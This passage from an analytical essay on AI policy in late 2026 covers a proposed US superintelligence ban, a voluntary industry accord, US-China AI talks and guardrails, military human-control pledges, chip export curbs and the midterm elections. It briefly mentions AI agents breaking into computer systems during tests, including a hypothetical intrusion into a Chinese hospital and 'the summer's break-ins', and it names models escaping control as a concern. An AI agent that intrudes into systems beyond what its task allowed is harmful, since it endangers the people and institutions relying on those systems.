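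Progressive Democrats want to settle this by law instead. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence six days before the accord. Their bill would require companies to get a federal permit to develop advanced AI, and the department could keep changing the threshold for what counts as advanced. The worst violators could face 20 years in prison, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

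A movable threshold would go out of date less easily than the compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order. But it would give one official great power over an industry, and companies might not know in advance whether a planned model was legal. A ban on superintelligence would also need its own definition, or it could outlaw everything the executive branch now calls "Super Intelligence".

The administration answers that companies understand their models best and already know they must control them. "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", Trump said once the accord had been signed and the Force's announcement was in preparation. He has also argued that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China. The voluntary approach has the advantage of speed, since Congress could not have passed a licensing law in the nine weeks between the accord and the December meeting. According to Open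 Magazine, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. The accord may then prove to be a first draft of regulation, but the critics' objection about incentives will remain if the framework stays voluntary.

Wang's essay of 22 November gave the critics support from inside one of the six companies. In 2025 he had urged Trump to win the "AI War". He now wrote that humanity should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to avoid one. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Wang himself made a much milder request, asking researchers to build technology that gives people more control over their lives.

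### The September talks with China

Before Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave Super Intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that when Xi arrived, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs.

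The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The incident channel could be the more useful of the two. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick message could explain what had happened, but Beijing would have to believe it. Each side would also have to admit embarrassing failures to a rival, which may limit how often the channel is used.

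The two governments described the agreement differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and that its own statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing's polite remark gave Trump something to announce without China conceding anything. It doesn't show that Chinese leaders have adopted an American view of superintelligence.

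### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes the phrase from that interview, but makes the result sound like a formal agreement.

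Reports of the Chinese readout, Beijing's official account of the meeting, don't include the phrase. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the readout mentioned greater cooperation on AI. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had asked for joint work to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with guardrails, but Xi had been saying similar things for more than a year.

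The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", again without details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a new position for a president who had insisted that regulating AI would help China. It was a change from September, when he had expected none. But in Shenzhen he had also said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. He may see no contradiction if he wants a few rules between governments and very few for American companies.

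Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Later in the interview he said only that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate the first version of the agreement but probably not the second.

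VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi was narrower, covering only the use of nuclear weapons, but the two governments announced it jointly. It will be hard to enforce an oral promise with no agreed wording, or even to accuse anyone of breaking it.

Human involvement may also achieve less than it seems to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is technically involved, but can hardly check the basis for the machine's recommendation. Liao wants governments to define in advance which decisions people must make.

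The agreement is consistent with both an expectation of AGI and ordinary caution about software in wartime. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", but he still wanted American laboratories to stay ahead. His stated reason was a present danger, the use of Chinese AI models in cyberattacks.

### The chip curbs of 16 November

Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres outside China. A Chinese laboratory can train a model without importing chips by renting them in another country, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. Biden's officials had tried to prevent this in 2023 and again in their diffusion framework, which Trump scrapped.

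Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that could be sold directly to China. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own. Jensen Huang, who had recently resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, had long made the same argument.

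Huang's departure is one reason to doubt that an AGI forecast caused the new curbs. KJZZ reports that he resigned after a scandal over a relationship with a woman who may be a Chinese spy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had agreed with Huang about selling chips to China, faced criticism for their ties, while Bessent favoured a harder line. The Straits Times attributes the curbs partly to these divisions within the administration. Even officials sceptical about AGI would have had good reason to act that week if they wanted to look firm on China.

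The administration risked Chinese retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its export bans on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need, was about to expire. The curbs on rented chips also fit the belief that total computing power will decide the contest. But China could still buy H200s, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI was both near and decisive.

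Trump went further at his press conference on 20 November, saying he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Doing so would undermine his own programme for exporting American AI and threaten OpenAI's projects in Norway, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. He raised the idea while urging American towns to accept data centres and make the companies pay to build there. A desire for local investment therefore explains this more simply than a belief that domestic computing power is about to become the main source of national power.

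### Washington, Beijing and the companies compared

The table shows the main public positions in December 2026. "Washington" here means the Trump administration, and "companies" means the leaders of the largest American AI developers and Nvidia.

| | Washington | Beijing | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How near is AGI?** | No official date; it calls present AI "Super Intelligence" | No official date; the five-year plan only promises to explore paths towards it | Often within a few years, though some leaders avoid giving dates |
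| **What does winning mean?** | Leading in models and chips, and having other countries use American technology | Using AI throughout the economy and depending less on foreign suppliers | For some a lasting lead over China, for others worldwide sales or an assistant for every user |
| **What is the main danger?** | Falling behind China, followed by cyberattacks | Dependence on foreign technology, loss of control, wasted investment and lost jobs | Models that escape control, Chinese competition and costly regulation |
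| **What policy do they prefer?** | Voluntary controls, faster construction and limits on chip sales | AI Plus, domestic chips and international rules that include China | Self-imposed audits and more electricity; Amodei and Altman also support a slower common pace |

Washington and Beijing are closer to each other on when AGI will arrive than either is to the companies. Neither government has published a date, and both run policies that would still be useful if AGI took decades. Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI; the administration did not ask for the task. Beijing's October guidelines warn against reckless investment, which would be a strange priority for a government racing to build AGI.

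The two governments differ more over dependence. Washington wants Chinese and other foreign developers to rely on American technology, while Beijing accepts slower progress to avoid that reliance. This dispute would continue even if both governments became certain that AGI was impossible.

The companies column leaves out the most disagreement. For example, Amodei and Huang wanted opposite policies on chip sales to China. People's forecasts also don't reliably predict the policies they recommend, since Wang has changed his advice but still believes that superintelligence is coming.

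### What the midterm elections may change

Democrats won a majority in the next Congress in the November midterm elections. Ansari wants the new majority to make a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence its first priorities. Neither is likely to become law soon, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The News International also notes that it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the ban.

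Democrats will gain other powers sooner. Their committee chairs will be able to demand documents, compel company leaders to testify under oath, and schedule the hearings on the summer's break-ins that House Democrats could only request in August. They could ask what forecasts the companies give their investors, and whether officials have received different ones. The testimony and documents might provide much better evidence about the influence of AGI beliefs than speeches have.

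Voters may have affected AI policy in a more practical way, through opposition to unlimited growth in data centres, which KJZZ reports came from people in both parties. Even a Republican who expects AGI in 2028 and wants America to build it first has to persuade a town to accept the noise from data centres. Trump's advice that towns should charge the companies shows that he is aware of the opposition.

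Lawmakers will soon have more information. The Pentagon's report on AGI is due on 31 January 2027, which is also the companies' deadline for minimum safety standards. The Super Intelligence Force is due to finish its study the next day.
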